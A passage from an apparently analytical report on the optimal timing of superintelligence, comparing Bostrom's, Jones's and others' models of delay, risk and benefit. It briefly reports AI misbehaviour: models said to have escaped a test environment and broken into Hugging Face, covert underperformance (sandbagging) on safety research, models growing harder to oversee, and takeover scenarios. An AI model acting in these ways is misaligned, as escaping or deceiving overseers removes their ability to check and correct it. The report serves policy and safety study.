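His model therefore has two phases, one before developers have a system they could launch and one after. In his main scenarios, safety work in the second phase lowers the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for five years after that, and 2% from then on. If the third rate is 5%, an initial risk of 50% falls to 35% in under four months, to 26% after 1.3 years and to 20% after 6.3 years.

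If the system existed today, the best pause before launching it would be 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for a risk of 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for a risk of 80% or more. Each pause ends exactly when Bostrom assumed that progress would slow down. He has a plausible reason to expect the burst of progress, but the lengths of the pauses come from numbers he chose for illustration, and a three-year burst might make the best pause three years long.

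He then lets people choose how fast to build the system as well. In one scenario, the risk starts at 50%, the system would normally take five years to build, and safety work would lower the risk by 5% a year during that time. The best plan is to build the system as quickly as possible, at once if that were feasible, and then pause for 1.3 years. He sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

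Rushing in this scenario means launching at a risk of 26% instead of 20% to spare people five more years of ordinary deaths. If we count only lives and use Bostrom's death rate of 1/40, an average of 72% of people alive today would survive both the wait and the launch if developers rushed, against 68% if they didn't. With today's actual death rate, 73% would survive with rushing and 76% without, so saving lives alone doesn't support Bostrom's conclusion. A reader who accepts the model's discounting and its hope of a better life may still reach that conclusion, because both favour speed.

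The second phase also depends on developers being able to keep a superintelligent system safely in the laboratory for months or years. Bostrom concedes that there may be no single moment of launch, and thinks his reasoning carries over to gradual deployment. But if a system can do its worst damage during testing, developers take the risk when they build it, and pausing afterwards may be too late. That strengthens the case for slowing down before the system is built. OpenAI's models were in a test environment when they escaped and broke into Hugging Face.

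### Pauses that go wrong

Bostrom warns that a date that seems best in theory may be impossible to reach, and that clumsy attempts to reach it could make things worse. An early pause might achieve nothing and leave people unwilling to try again when it would help. Governments might exempt military projects, which would move research to places with less public oversight, or might write rules that produce paperwork without reducing the danger. Less careful developers elsewhere might take over the work. A pause could also build up a dangerous overhang of chips and algorithms.

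A temporary pause could also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off for another minute. A similar delay could happen without any indecision if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, because each new group of leaders may have its own reasons to wait a few more decades.

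He finds a pause relatively attractive when a leading company uses its head start for safety work, because the pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. He notes that these leads are now only a few months long. A government moratorium could last longer but carries more of the dangers above, and a strictly enforced worldwide ban might leave nowhere for AI development to resume. Short agreements between close rivals, with inspectors checking that the largest data centres are idle, might avoid some of these problems.

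Bostrom gives no probabilities for any of these failures, so his list cannot show that pausing is worse than not pausing. Planners can still use it to check a proposal. For example, a pause with a fixed end date and inspections avoids several of the problems he describes. He also writes that his analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

### Killing 97% to give 3% long lives

In a footnote, Bostrom allows the catastrophe probability to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. A critic in the online discussion of the paper imagined somebody killing 97% of all people at random and giving the remaining 3% lives of 1,400 years. Average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 42, so on that reading the killing would pass the break-even test, just as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone does. Almost anybody would call the killing an atrocity. The launch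 is arguably worse, since it would probably leave nobody alive, whereas the survivors of the killing could have children and rebuild.

Bostrom replied that he had never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. The test shows only when average lifespan goes up, and his later models include some of what it leaves out. He also thought that killing people might differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers were the same. Such a lottery would also leave people with extremely unequal lives, which some people object to even if everyone had the same chance.

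His first reply is fair, but the critic answered that the later models have the same problem with smaller numbers. With a starting risk of 50% and 10% progress, the best launch in the table above still carries a 20.6% risk, or about 1.7 billion expected deaths.

The distinction between killing people and letting them die may count against launching. Developers who launch a system that kills people cause those deaths, whereas cancer and old age cause most of the deaths during a delay. Supporters of faster AI answer that a government harms patients when it forcibly blocks a cure they would have received. That is a reasonable objection to treating delay as harmless, but it does not make the two harms equal, because the patients lose a treatment that might have worked, while the launch could kill healthy people who never agreed to take part.

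### Outcomes missing from the comparison

People might also reach very long lives without superintelligence. Bostrom models this by assuming that the death rate falls, when a system becomes available, to the level he expects after a successful launch. For a system that exists today with a 50% risk, the best pause then grows from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 if people discount the future at 1.5% instead of 3%. Even the expectation of better medicine could justify a longer wait. If people were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they would expect to age no more during a 50-year wait than they now do in ten years.

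Critics in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the paper never estimates how likely people are to live far longer without superintelligence, although this could greatly change its answer. In the break-even test, a 10% chance of living 1,400 years without superintelligence would raise average remaining life from 40 years to 176 and lower the break-even probability from 97% to 87%. A 50% chance would lower it to 49%.

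Bostrom agreed in reply that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile, but noted that it had been slow. He was more hopeful about help from AI short of superintelligence, and saw this as another reason to pause late, when the available AI is most useful. This fits Amodei's hopes for curing diseases with AI. If such AI can do much of that work, a delay before superintelligence would lead to fewer deaths than Bostrom's calculations suggest.

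One commenter raised cryonics, the practice of freezing people who have died in the hope that future doctors can revive them. If it works, someone who dies during a delay may still have a chance at a long life. Bostrom thinks there is a fair chance that existing methods preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone uses them.

Other omissions strengthen the case against waiting. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill a large part of the population before superintelligence could help prevent it. If the yearly death rate doubled once a system existed, the best pause for a 20% risk would shrink from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. In the discussion, Bostrom wrote that if people could become safe both individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would probably favour developing AI much more slowly.

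Bostrom's catastrophe probability covers only human extinction. Since a misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive, he suggests that people could tolerate an even higher chance of misalignment than of extinction. A commenter argued instead for more caution, because the worst outcome in Bostrom's models is death, but a superintelligence, or a small group controlling one, might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. On this view, anyone who would rather die than live like that should demand a safer launch than the models imply.

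### Consent, and what people want besides a long life

Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that developers need people's informed consent before they build superintelligence, and objects that Bostrom never mentions it. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to support a launch, but doesn't require unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. The poll in which 64% of respondents supported prohibiting superintelligence for now suggests that developers lack such a majority in the United States, let alone the world.

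Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. He predicts that if ordinary people were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept in return for living to 1,000, they would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, or even 1%. He regards the paper's stated limits as a way of escaping responsibility, because if readers take its results as advice, Bostrom can say that he was only exploring one moral view.

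Jan Kulveit, a safety researcher, made a similar criticism in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that some also want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom answered that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct as a whole, but that it may be part of a better view and is worth studying separately. In his comparison, too, the patient would make the final decision and the analysis would only inform it.

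Bostrom argues that the effects of caring about family roughly cancel. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier one for hers. This is reasonable if people care only about how long their relatives live. It leaves out the wish for humanity to continue, which has no counterpart favoring an earlier launch. Bostrom acknowledged this to Kulveit and said it belonged in a separate analysis of how to avoid extinction.

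*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* argues for focusing on the near term because nobody can reliably predict anything further off. Its author is deeply reluctant to accept great and definite harm to living people in exchange for speculative benefits. The difficulty of prediction is a good reason to distrust claims about what will happen in a million years. But an AI catastrophe would kill people who are alive now, and the 1,400-year lives used to justify hurrying are also a speculative benefit, most of which would come centuries from now.

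Even a modest concern for future generations can move the best launch date back by years. The critic who devised the 97% example also recalculated Bostrom's waiting times for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for those generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, a purely self-interested person would do best to launch after about eight months, and could expect to live another 1,120 years. Someone willing to make the sacrifice could wait 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%, and still expect to live another 1,008 years.

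## How the value of wealth and of future people changes the answer

Superintelligence might make people very rich as well as long-lived, and it may determine whether later generations exist. Two people who agree on every fact about AI can still differ by decades on the best launch date if one cares more about extra wealth or about future people.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, final version 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs greater wealth against the risk of extinction. He imagines an AI that makes consumption (people's spending on goods and services) grow at a rate *g* but carries a yearly risk *δ* of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years, *T*, to run the AI, then switches it off and keeps the wealth. For simplicity, he assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once.

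Let *c* be consumption per person as a multiple of today's, and *u*(*c*) the welfare a person gets from a year at that level. Expected welfare is then proportional to

e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*), where *c* = e^(*gT*).

Another year of running the AI brings a chance *δ* of losing *u*(*c*), and raises consumption by a proportion *g*, which is worth *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*). Society should stop when the loss equals the gain:

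*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/*δ*

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American policymakers value the life of a 40-year-old, who might live another 40 years, at about $10 million. That makes a year worth $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and extra money is less useful to them, so the ratio rises from six until it reaches *g*/*δ*.

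How quickly welfare rises with consumption depends on risk aversion, which here measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. With a risk aversion of 1, or log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, while with a risk aversion of 2, welfare approaches a fixed ceiling as consumption grows. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption today, the two formulas are *u* = 6 + ln *c* and *u* = 7 − 1/*c*.

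Suppose AI brings 10% yearly growth and a 1% yearly risk, so *g*/*δ* is 10. With log utility, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln *c*, which reaches 10 when people consume 55 times as much as today. That takes 40 years, and the total risk is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. With a risk aversion of 2, the value of a year is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 57% higher than today. That takes 4.5 years, and the total risk is 4.4%. Both results match Jones's.

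He also works out the case of a 2% yearly risk. The other rows of this table apply his formula.

| Yearly risk | Log utility | Risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 years, 50% total risk | 11 years, 5.3% |
| 1% | 40 years, 33% | 4.5 years, 4.4% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 years, 9.5% | 11 months, 1.4% |
| 2% | never start | never start |

People with log utility won't run the AI at all if the yearly risk is above about 1.7%, because a year of life is already worth too much to them. Below that level, they accept more total risk as the AI gets safer, since they run it for much longer. Jones made up the yearly risks for illustration, and nobody knows the real figure well enough to tell 1% from 2%, so log utility gives very little guidance here.

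Another reason Jones dislikes log utility is that it implies people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite wealth. The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, puts measured risk aversion at around 1.5. With that value and a yearly risk of 1%, Jones's formula gives about eight years of running the AI and a total risk of 8%.

Poor people have more to gain from growth, so they can reasonably accept more danger. With a risk aversion of 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, someone who consumes half the American average would want to run the AI for 11 years, at a total risk of 11%, while someone who consumes twice the average would never switch it on. A single worldwide pace cannot suit both, even if they have the same tastes and the same beliefs about AI.

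The same value of life can be used to estimate how much safety is worth. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones calculates that at $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. He estimates that during the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. On these figures, a slowdown that cost a whole year's output and lowered the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point would be worthwhile, even for people who care only about their own lives.

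### Longer lives are worth more risk than wealth

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at launch, and society either launches the AI or never does. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. AI raises growth to 10%, or makes everyone infinitely rich at once, and may also halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. Jones finds the highest risk at which launching is still worthwhile.

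| What AI brings | Near-log utility | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite wealth | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, lives twice as long | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite wealth, lives twice as long | 95% | 30% | 27% |

With a risk aversion of 2, infinite wealth is worth barely more than fast growth. Welfare from a year of life is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so infinite wealth would raise it by a sixth. If the economy would otherwise not grow, that improvement would justify a 14% risk. But ordinary growth will deliver about half of the improvement anyway, given how Jones discounts the future, so the acceptable risk falls to 7%.

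Longer life has no such ceiling, because a second century of life is as good as the first apart from discounting. In Jones's model, halving the death rate makes the future a third more valuable, which is worth a 25% risk of extinction even without extra wealth. He explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units" because both change how many years people live. Medicine is therefore a much stronger argument for developing AI quickly than economic growth is.

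The choice between launching now and never launching still leaves out pace, so this report uses Jones's growth, death and discount rates to illustrate when a one-year delay would be justified. The probability of catastrophe starts at 3%, and the table shows how many percentage points the delay must cut from it.

| What a year's delay postpones | Log utility | Risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 0.68 | 0.14 |
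| 10% growth, lives twice as long | 1.09 | 0.60 |

A person with a risk aversion of 2 who expects only wealth from AI would accept a year's delay if it cut the risk from 3% to 2.86%. A person with log utility who also expects much longer lives would accept the same delay only if it cut the risk to below 2%.

Jones's models leave out several things that matter for pace. In them, people can't make AI safer or learn about its dangers while using it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes such learning. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the risk of extinction is much worse, and he notes that their view could justify more caution.

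### Growth without AI, and room for a pause

In Jones's first model, the economy stops growing for good once society switches the AI off, which overstates what society loses by stopping. Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (2024) instead assumes 2% yearly growth without AI. With nearly log utility, 10% growth under AI and a 1% yearly existential risk, the optimal running time falls from 37 years to 15. (The starting figure is 37 rather than 40 because Houlden sets risk aversion at 1.01.) With a risk aversion of 2 or 3, it becomes best not to run the AI at all. Stopping looks better in this version because AI adds only eight percentage points of growth, and people still get richer without it.

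Houlden then adds pauses for safety work, assuming that AI would bring 30% growth. A six-month pause that reduces the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9% raises the value of the future by up to 3.3% in some cases and lowers it by around 0.4% in others. A pause helps most when people still value additional wealth and don't discount the future much. Such people plan to use the AI for a long time, so they benefit more from lowering its yearly risk.

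He also estimated the best pause length, assuming each year of pausing lowers the yearly risk by about 10%. He found best pauses of 5 and 13 years in two cases with low risk aversion, while his table showed no pause for people with higher risk aversion. In August 2025 he added a correction explaining that his code had returned pause lengths that were better than similar lengths but not the best overall. New code finds worthwhile pauses in cases where the table had none.

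The correction matters less than it might seem. In a recalculation made for this report, with a risk aversion of 2 and a 5% discount rate, the best pause is about two and a half years, but it improves on starting at once by less than 0.1%. The timing makes almost no difference to people who discount the future that heavily and value extra wealth so little. Any longevity benefit would make the timing matter more to them, but Houlden leaves such benefits out when calculating these pauses.

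### "Astronomical Waste"

Jones's second model includes people born in the future but discounts their welfare. Bostrom considered what follows if future people count fully. He did so twenty years before he calculated launch dates for living people.

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with what looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has around 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than 10 trillion potential human lives. If people could also live as computer simulations, the loss would be around 10^29 potential lives a second.

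Bostrom reaches the opposite conclusion, because extinction would lose all of those lives and a delay loses only a tiny fraction. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts one billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of it, the same expected loss as one percentage point of extinction risk. A ten-year delay loses one part in 100 million. On the impersonal view, slowing down for a decade is therefore worthwhile if it makes extinction even slightly less likely. The reference entry *Astronomical waste* points out that many writers now use the term for the loss of the whole future rather than the loss from delay.

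Bostrom recognized in 2003 that the person-affecting view might give a different answer. A utilitarian who counts only existing people must balance speed against safety, while one who also counts future people should always choose safety.

The figure of 10 million years depends on humanity having a long future. Harris's *Summary* describes an objection by the philosopher David Thorstad, who finds that reducing existential risk is worth less when the risk is high. Suppose that humanity faces a 20% chance of extinction every century, and that superintelligence does nothing to change this. Humanity can then expect to last about 450 more years, so reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth four and a half years of delay instead of 10 million. Bostrom's argument therefore needs the additional assumption that humanity will become much safer than it is now, which many people hope superintelligence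 would bring about.

### How long to wait for the sake of future people

Bostrom wrote in a note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he might never get round to the impersonal version of his analysis. Damon Binder published a minimal model of the problem in 2021. The illustration below, made for this report, uses the same trade-off.

The only aim is to maximise the chance that humanity survives the launch and has a long future. Delay is risky because something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, might wipe humanity out first, with a yearly probability of *h*. As in the model for living people, the catastrophe probability *p* starts at 50% and falls continuously at the safety progress rate *k*. The model assumes that a successful launch ends the other risks.

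A year of waiting lowers the chance of success by *h*(1 − *p*), because humanity may die out in a year that would have ended in a good launch. It raises the chance by *kp*. Waiting is worthwhile while *kp* is greater than *h*(1 − *p*), or

*p* > *h* / (*k* + *h*).

If other extinction risks total 0.1% a year and safety progress is 10% a year, the right side is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. Reducing the AI risk from 50% to 1% takes 39 years. Humanity then has a 95% chance of surviving, compared with 50% if developers launch at once and 80% if they wait 9.5 years, the optimum in the simplified person-affecting model.

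| Safety progress rate | Best wait for existing people | Best wait for humanity's future | Catastrophe probability after the longer wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | none | 171 years | 9% |
| 3% a year | 4.1 years | 91 years | 3% |
| 10% a year | 9.5 years | 39 years | 1% |
| 20% a year | 7.7 years | 23 years | 0.5% |
| 50% a year | 4.8 years | 11 years | 0.2% |

At 1% progress, the two views differ greatly. Nearly two centuries of slow improvement are worthwhile for the sake of humanity's future.

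A 39-year wait would be terrible for many people now alive. At the present rate, around 2.4 billion people would die in that time, and an earlier launch might have saved some of them. The impersonal calculation leaves out these deaths because they do not affect whether humanity survives.

Safety research is unlikely to improve at a steady 10% a year for four decades. Slower progress would lengthen the best wait, unless progress almost stopped. When the probability of catastrophe is 20%, waiting is still worthwhile if safety work lowers it by at least 0.4% of its value each year, for example from 20% to 19.92%. The best wait depends more on the estimate of other dangers. If those dangers amounted to 1% a year instead of 0.1%, the best wait at 10% progress would fall from 39 years to 17, and people should accept a 9% risk at launch.

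Never launching does badly in this model too. At a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, humanity has an even chance of dying out within about 700 years. Someone who cares about the very long future therefore has reason to want a late launch but not a permanent ban, unless humanity can become safe some other way.

That helps to explain a surprising result in Jones's paper, which lowers the discount rate so that future people count for more. If AI brings infinite wealth but does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk then falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with a risk aversion of 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. With births unchanged, fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever, and a low discount rate makes that growth very valuable. But Jones compares launching now with never launching. If launching later is also an option, a more valuable future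 is also a stronger reason to wait until launching is safer.

The 91% figure also depends on the assumption that a population's value is proportional to its size. harsimony varies that assumption in a case where AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. A planner who values every additional person equally would accept a 52% extinction risk. A planner who values each additional person less as the population grows would accept 36% or 8%, depending on how quickly that value declines.

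### If AI systems outlive humanity

The impersonal model treats an AI catastrophe as the end of everything valuable. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, objects that an AI takeover may not fit this description. An asteroid strike could end civilisation for good, but AI systems that killed or replaced us might go on to settle the galaxy. If they were conscious and their lives went well, an impartial utilitarian would have no reason to care that they were not human.

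Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay implicitly depends on a wish to preserve the human species rather than on utilitarianism. He compares AI succession to each generation dying and leaving the world to the next. He still thinks killing everyone alive would be a moral disaster, but he counts it as a loss to those people, which they must weigh against what faster AI might do for them. A ten-year pause that cut the probability of catastrophe from 2% to 1% would save about 80 million lives on average, while about 680 million people would die of other causes during the pause. This favours speed only if AI could have prevented a good part of those deaths.

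*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses a similar choice as a single number, λ. At λ = 0, AI is strictly a tool, so any resources AI agents use for their own ends, without benefiting people, are wasted. At λ = 1, the agents are humanity's descendants, and what they consume counts as welfare.

Suppose that a world run by AI after a catastrophe would have a share *s* of the value of a future in which humanity survives. In the impersonal model, this multiplies the catastrophe probability at which people should launch by 1/(1 − *s*). With 10% safety progress and other risks of 0.1% a year, that probability is 2% if the AI world is half as good, and the best wait falls from 39 years to 32. If the AI world is 90% as good, the probability is 10% and the best wait is 16 years. Barnett's argument removes the case for waiting only if the AI world is at least about 98% as good.

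Barnett could accept that arithmetic, because he thinks an AI civilisation may turn out to be much better or much worse than ours. He argues that, without evidence about which, impartial people should not assume it would be worse. His critics answer that he has not shown the two to be comparable either. They doubt that AI systems will have experiences that matter, and they expect the systems' goals to differ from people's. Children share most of their parents' values through genes and culture, and humans are likely to have a much weaker link with AI. Barnett replies that these systems won't be random alien minds, because developers will train them on human writing.

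How a takeover happens also gives some evidence about *s*. A system that kills eight billion people to achieve its goals gives their welfare little weight, which suggests it may treat other conscious beings badly too. This is a reason to expect *s* to be lower after a violent takeover than after a gradual handover to AI systems that people had chosen to trust.

Other critics accept the charge. They value humanity's survival for its own sake, or think that living people owe something to the human generations that would otherwise follow. Barnett asks them to choose between 100 more years of utopia, after which everyone dies painlessly and conscious aliens take over, and two years of misery, after which new humans replace everyone. He expects most people to choose the utopia, and they probably would. But the utopia also gives everyone 98 extra years of happy life, so choosing it shows only that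 people don't value the species' survival above everything else.

If Barnett is right, people who want delay for the sake of humanity's future should either say that they care about humans in particular, which many would be comfortable doing, or argue that AI successors would have worse lives. He doesn't claim that his outlook is better than theirs, or that a utilitarian argument for delay is impossible.

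### When the views conflict

One response to the conflict is to give each view some weight. But if every possible future life counts as much as a present one, trillions of them outweigh everyone alive even at a small weight. It is fairer to score each launch date by how close it comes to the best result on each view. With a 50% starting risk, 10% safety progress and equal weights, the best compromise in the simplified models is to launch after about 15 years, at a risk of 11%. Existing people then get 96% of their longest possible life expectancy, and humanity gets 92% of its best chance of a long future. If the launch waited the full 39 years, existing people would get only 61% of their longest possible life expectancy.

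Using equal weights is a value judgement, and so is choosing a scoring method. An analyst can avoid making these judgements for readers by reporting the risk and the lost benefits separately. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a period of rapid progress in which full speed carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. One slower policy reduces this to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value they would have had from AI services over five years. Gan does not convert the lost services into an equivalent risk, so readers can weigh the two by their own values.

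Elected governments or the public could then choose between such options. Most people can say whether they would accept a 1-in-12 chance of disaster in return for cheaper services or earlier cures, even though they have no opinion about risk aversion coefficients. A vote would also let people act on more than one motive, as most do when they think about their children. But future people would still have no vote, and voters and governments seldom pay much attention to anyone who might live centuries from now. Poor and elderly voters may also have good reason to accept dangers that others would refuse, so a majority could impose a risk of death on a large minority who had voted against it.

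People who disagree about how much future generations matter may not need to settle that disagreement soon. With safety progress of 10% a year and a 50% starting risk, even those who care only about existing people should wait 9.5 years to launch, so both sides can support the same policy until then. Faster safety research would also help both sides. If progress doubled to 20% a year, the gap between their preferred launch dates would fall from 30 years to 15.

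## Judging whether extra time makes AI safer

Nobody has measured the rate of safety progress. The rates in Bostrom's model, and in the simplified models built on it, are illustrative. Yet for someone who cares about humanity's long future, lowering the assumed rate from 10% a year to 1% lengthens the best wait from 39 years to 171.

Even a rough estimate of the safety progress rate can sometimes be enough to decide whether to wait another year. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, estimates that a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight future people get. If the probability starts at 20%, a one-point cut is a safety progress rate of only 5% a year. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is giving his own views, thinks researchers could easily manage this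 for several years, though maybe not for decades, since they would solve the easier problems first.

If the risk starts at 1%, cutting it by one percentage point would eliminate it. Carlsmith criticises people who would support long restraint even at such low risks without asking how fast safety is improving.

### A year or two, or many years

Amodei thinks that in 2023 there was no good answer to what anyone would do with extra time. He now calls the current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong, so he expects a lot from another year or two. Lifland expects that it will take many years to learn, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even if AI does much of the research. An earlier essay, *We're not ready*, said that even decades "might or might not be enough".

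Some of this disagreement may be about how much risk to accept. Suppose the probability of catastrophe starts at 20% and each year of work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk.

| Share removed each year | Risk after two years | Time until the risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 28 years |
| 30% | 10% | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 5% | 4.3 years |
| 80% | 0.8% | 1.9 years |

If work reduces the risk by 30% a year, two years halve it, which fits Amodei's claim. Reaching 1% takes more than eight years, which fits Lifland's. Amodei and Lifland could therefore agree about the rate and still recommend very different delays.

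In November, Amodei wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and Lifland takes him to mean that a slowdown within the United States might be enough. To cut the risk from 20% to 1% in two years, researchers would have to remove nearly four fifths of what remains each year.

Amodei may not think that most of the improvement must come from new research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes Amodei's position as a belief in operational excellence combined with moderate caution. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, and that careless developers can make the risks much worse. But he objects that Amodei asserts, without argument, that careful work will be enough for superintelligence.

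### Who would do the research

Human alignment researchers are scarce and slow. Carlsmith expects that if the problem is hard and they have to solve it without AI help, they will need a very long time. AI systems could do the work much faster, but they need computing power, and researchers need access to fairly capable models. A rule that shut down all advanced AI would therefore stop the research that Carlsmith most wants a pause to allow.

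Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would instead use the time to enhance human intelligence, because they think people are not yet clever enough to solve alignment. Carlsmith expects most versions of this plan to take more than a decade, since scientists would have to develop the enhancement, create people who have it, and then wait for those people to do the research. Copying human brains into software might allow faster research afterwards, but Carlsmith cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. A two-year pause would do little for either project.

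Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, described a much shorter pause to Reed (2026). Just before training a very dangerous model, companies could stop for a few months and move resources from capabilities to safety. They could also use safer algorithms that run two to ten times slower, which no company would choose during a race.

Irving's new organisation, Resolution, plans to use mathematics and small experiments to study problems that arise only when AI exceeds human level. If researchers proved that a training method fails at that level, developers could drop it before relying on it. This kind of work doesn't require the latest models, so some researchers could have put extra time to use even in 2023. Similarly, researchers first tried reinforcement learning from human feedback, now a standard way to make chatbots behave, on video games and simulated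 robots.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

The most direct evidence concerns the narrower question of whether training that makes a model behave well in some situations also makes it behave well in others.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes training that carried over to new situations. Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly. The two accounts may differ because some methods carry over better than others.

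Finding out which methods make AI safer takes time. A company in a hurry might train a model on cases much like those in its safety test, see the scores rise and move on. With more time, its researchers could compare several methods and test the model in situations unlike those it was trained on.

Irving gave Reed an example of good behaviour that did not carry over to a new task. Around 2022, his team at DeepMind trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. When they also trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions politely but would write horribly racist poems. He expects a larger change of this kind when models pass human level, and all the evidence so far comes from models that are still below it in important ways. He recalls disagreeing about this in 2018 or 2019 with Amodei, who expected that a model trained on good behaviour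 would go on behaving well as it got bigger.

If Irving is right, real progress on today's models could still give a misleading estimate of the safety progress rate. Suppose the catastrophe probability is 20%. Half of it comes from faults that researchers can find in existing models, and each year they remove half of the remaining risk from these faults. The other half comes from faults that appear only above human level, which current research does nothing to reduce. The catastrophe probability then falls to 15% after one year, 12.5% after two and 10.3% after five. The safety progress rate is 25% in the first year but only 3% in the fifth. Extrapolating from the first year would give a risk below 5% after five years, less than half the true figure.

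*Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with the head of the Alignment Research Center, who recently joined OpenAI's board. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Using several would help if they failed for unrelated reasons. If four such approaches each had a 40% chance of working, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. But they could all fail together if they all depend on models behaving the same way above human level as they did below it.

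A low risk from today's models would be little evidence that alignment research is going well, because a badly aligned model can still be too weak to cause a catastrophe. Yearly risk assessments could therefore keep showing low risk until the models became dangerous, even if alignment research had made no progress.

### Relying on AI for safety work

Many hopes about what a short delay could achieve depend on AI doing the safety research. Christiano describes the current plan as partly a hope that AI systems will work out how to control superintelligence while rapidly improving themselves.

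OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) describes the danger that a model may do worse work on safety research without disclosing it. Suppose a model completes only 60% of the safety research it could do. A year of its work is then worth about seven months at full effort, and managers who don't know this will overestimate how much safety research they are getting.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Waiting for AI systems that are better at research may therefore bring more help with safety, but that help may be harder to check.

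### Early delay and late delay

The same delay may be worth more at one time than another. The main argument for delaying late is that researchers can then study systems close to the dangerous ones and get more help from AI. Bostrom's two-phase result, a fast start followed by a late pause, depends on this. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues for going slowly through a critical window of capabilities, when work to reduce risk has the most effect. On this view, a pause long before the window uses up patience and political support that people will need later.

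Christiano wants companies to pause now because he doubts they could manage a late pause. He sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If a company built such a system and held it back for safety testing, there is a good chance that the system, or the methods for building it, would leak or be stolen. Once someone else had it, the company might be unable to slow down even if it saw its own models going wrong. So he wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. He also doubts they can currently assess risks well enough to notice in time that a pause is necessary.

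Irving, too, says governments should slow AI development now, and that it would have been better to start earlier. Carlsmith adds that capable AI may increase people's ability to make biological weapons faster than defences improve. If so, the world would be more dangerous during a late pause than during an early one.

Whether it is better to delay now or just before launch depends heavily on security, as an invented example shows. Suppose a six-month delay now would cut the probability of catastrophe by 10%, while the same delay just before launch would cut it by 30% if nobody stole the system. If a theft only wasted the delay, the later delay would be better as long as the chance of avoiding theft was above one in three. If a theft also raised the probability of catastrophe by 10%, that chance would have to be above one in two.

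Companies can improve security, and governments can train inspectors and pass laws, without a superintelligent system to study. It makes sense to do that work early and save as much delay as possible for later. Christiano's case for pausing immediately is strongest if AI is improving too quickly for these preparations to finish in time.

### When a pause ends in a jump

An overhang can cancel much of a delay. As in the earlier example of frozen compute, suppose the computing power available for training quadruples each year and algorithmic efficiency triples. Suppose also that governments bar companies from training new frontier models for one year, then let them use everything they have accumulated.

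| What grows during the pause | Effective compute at the end, compared with the start | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|
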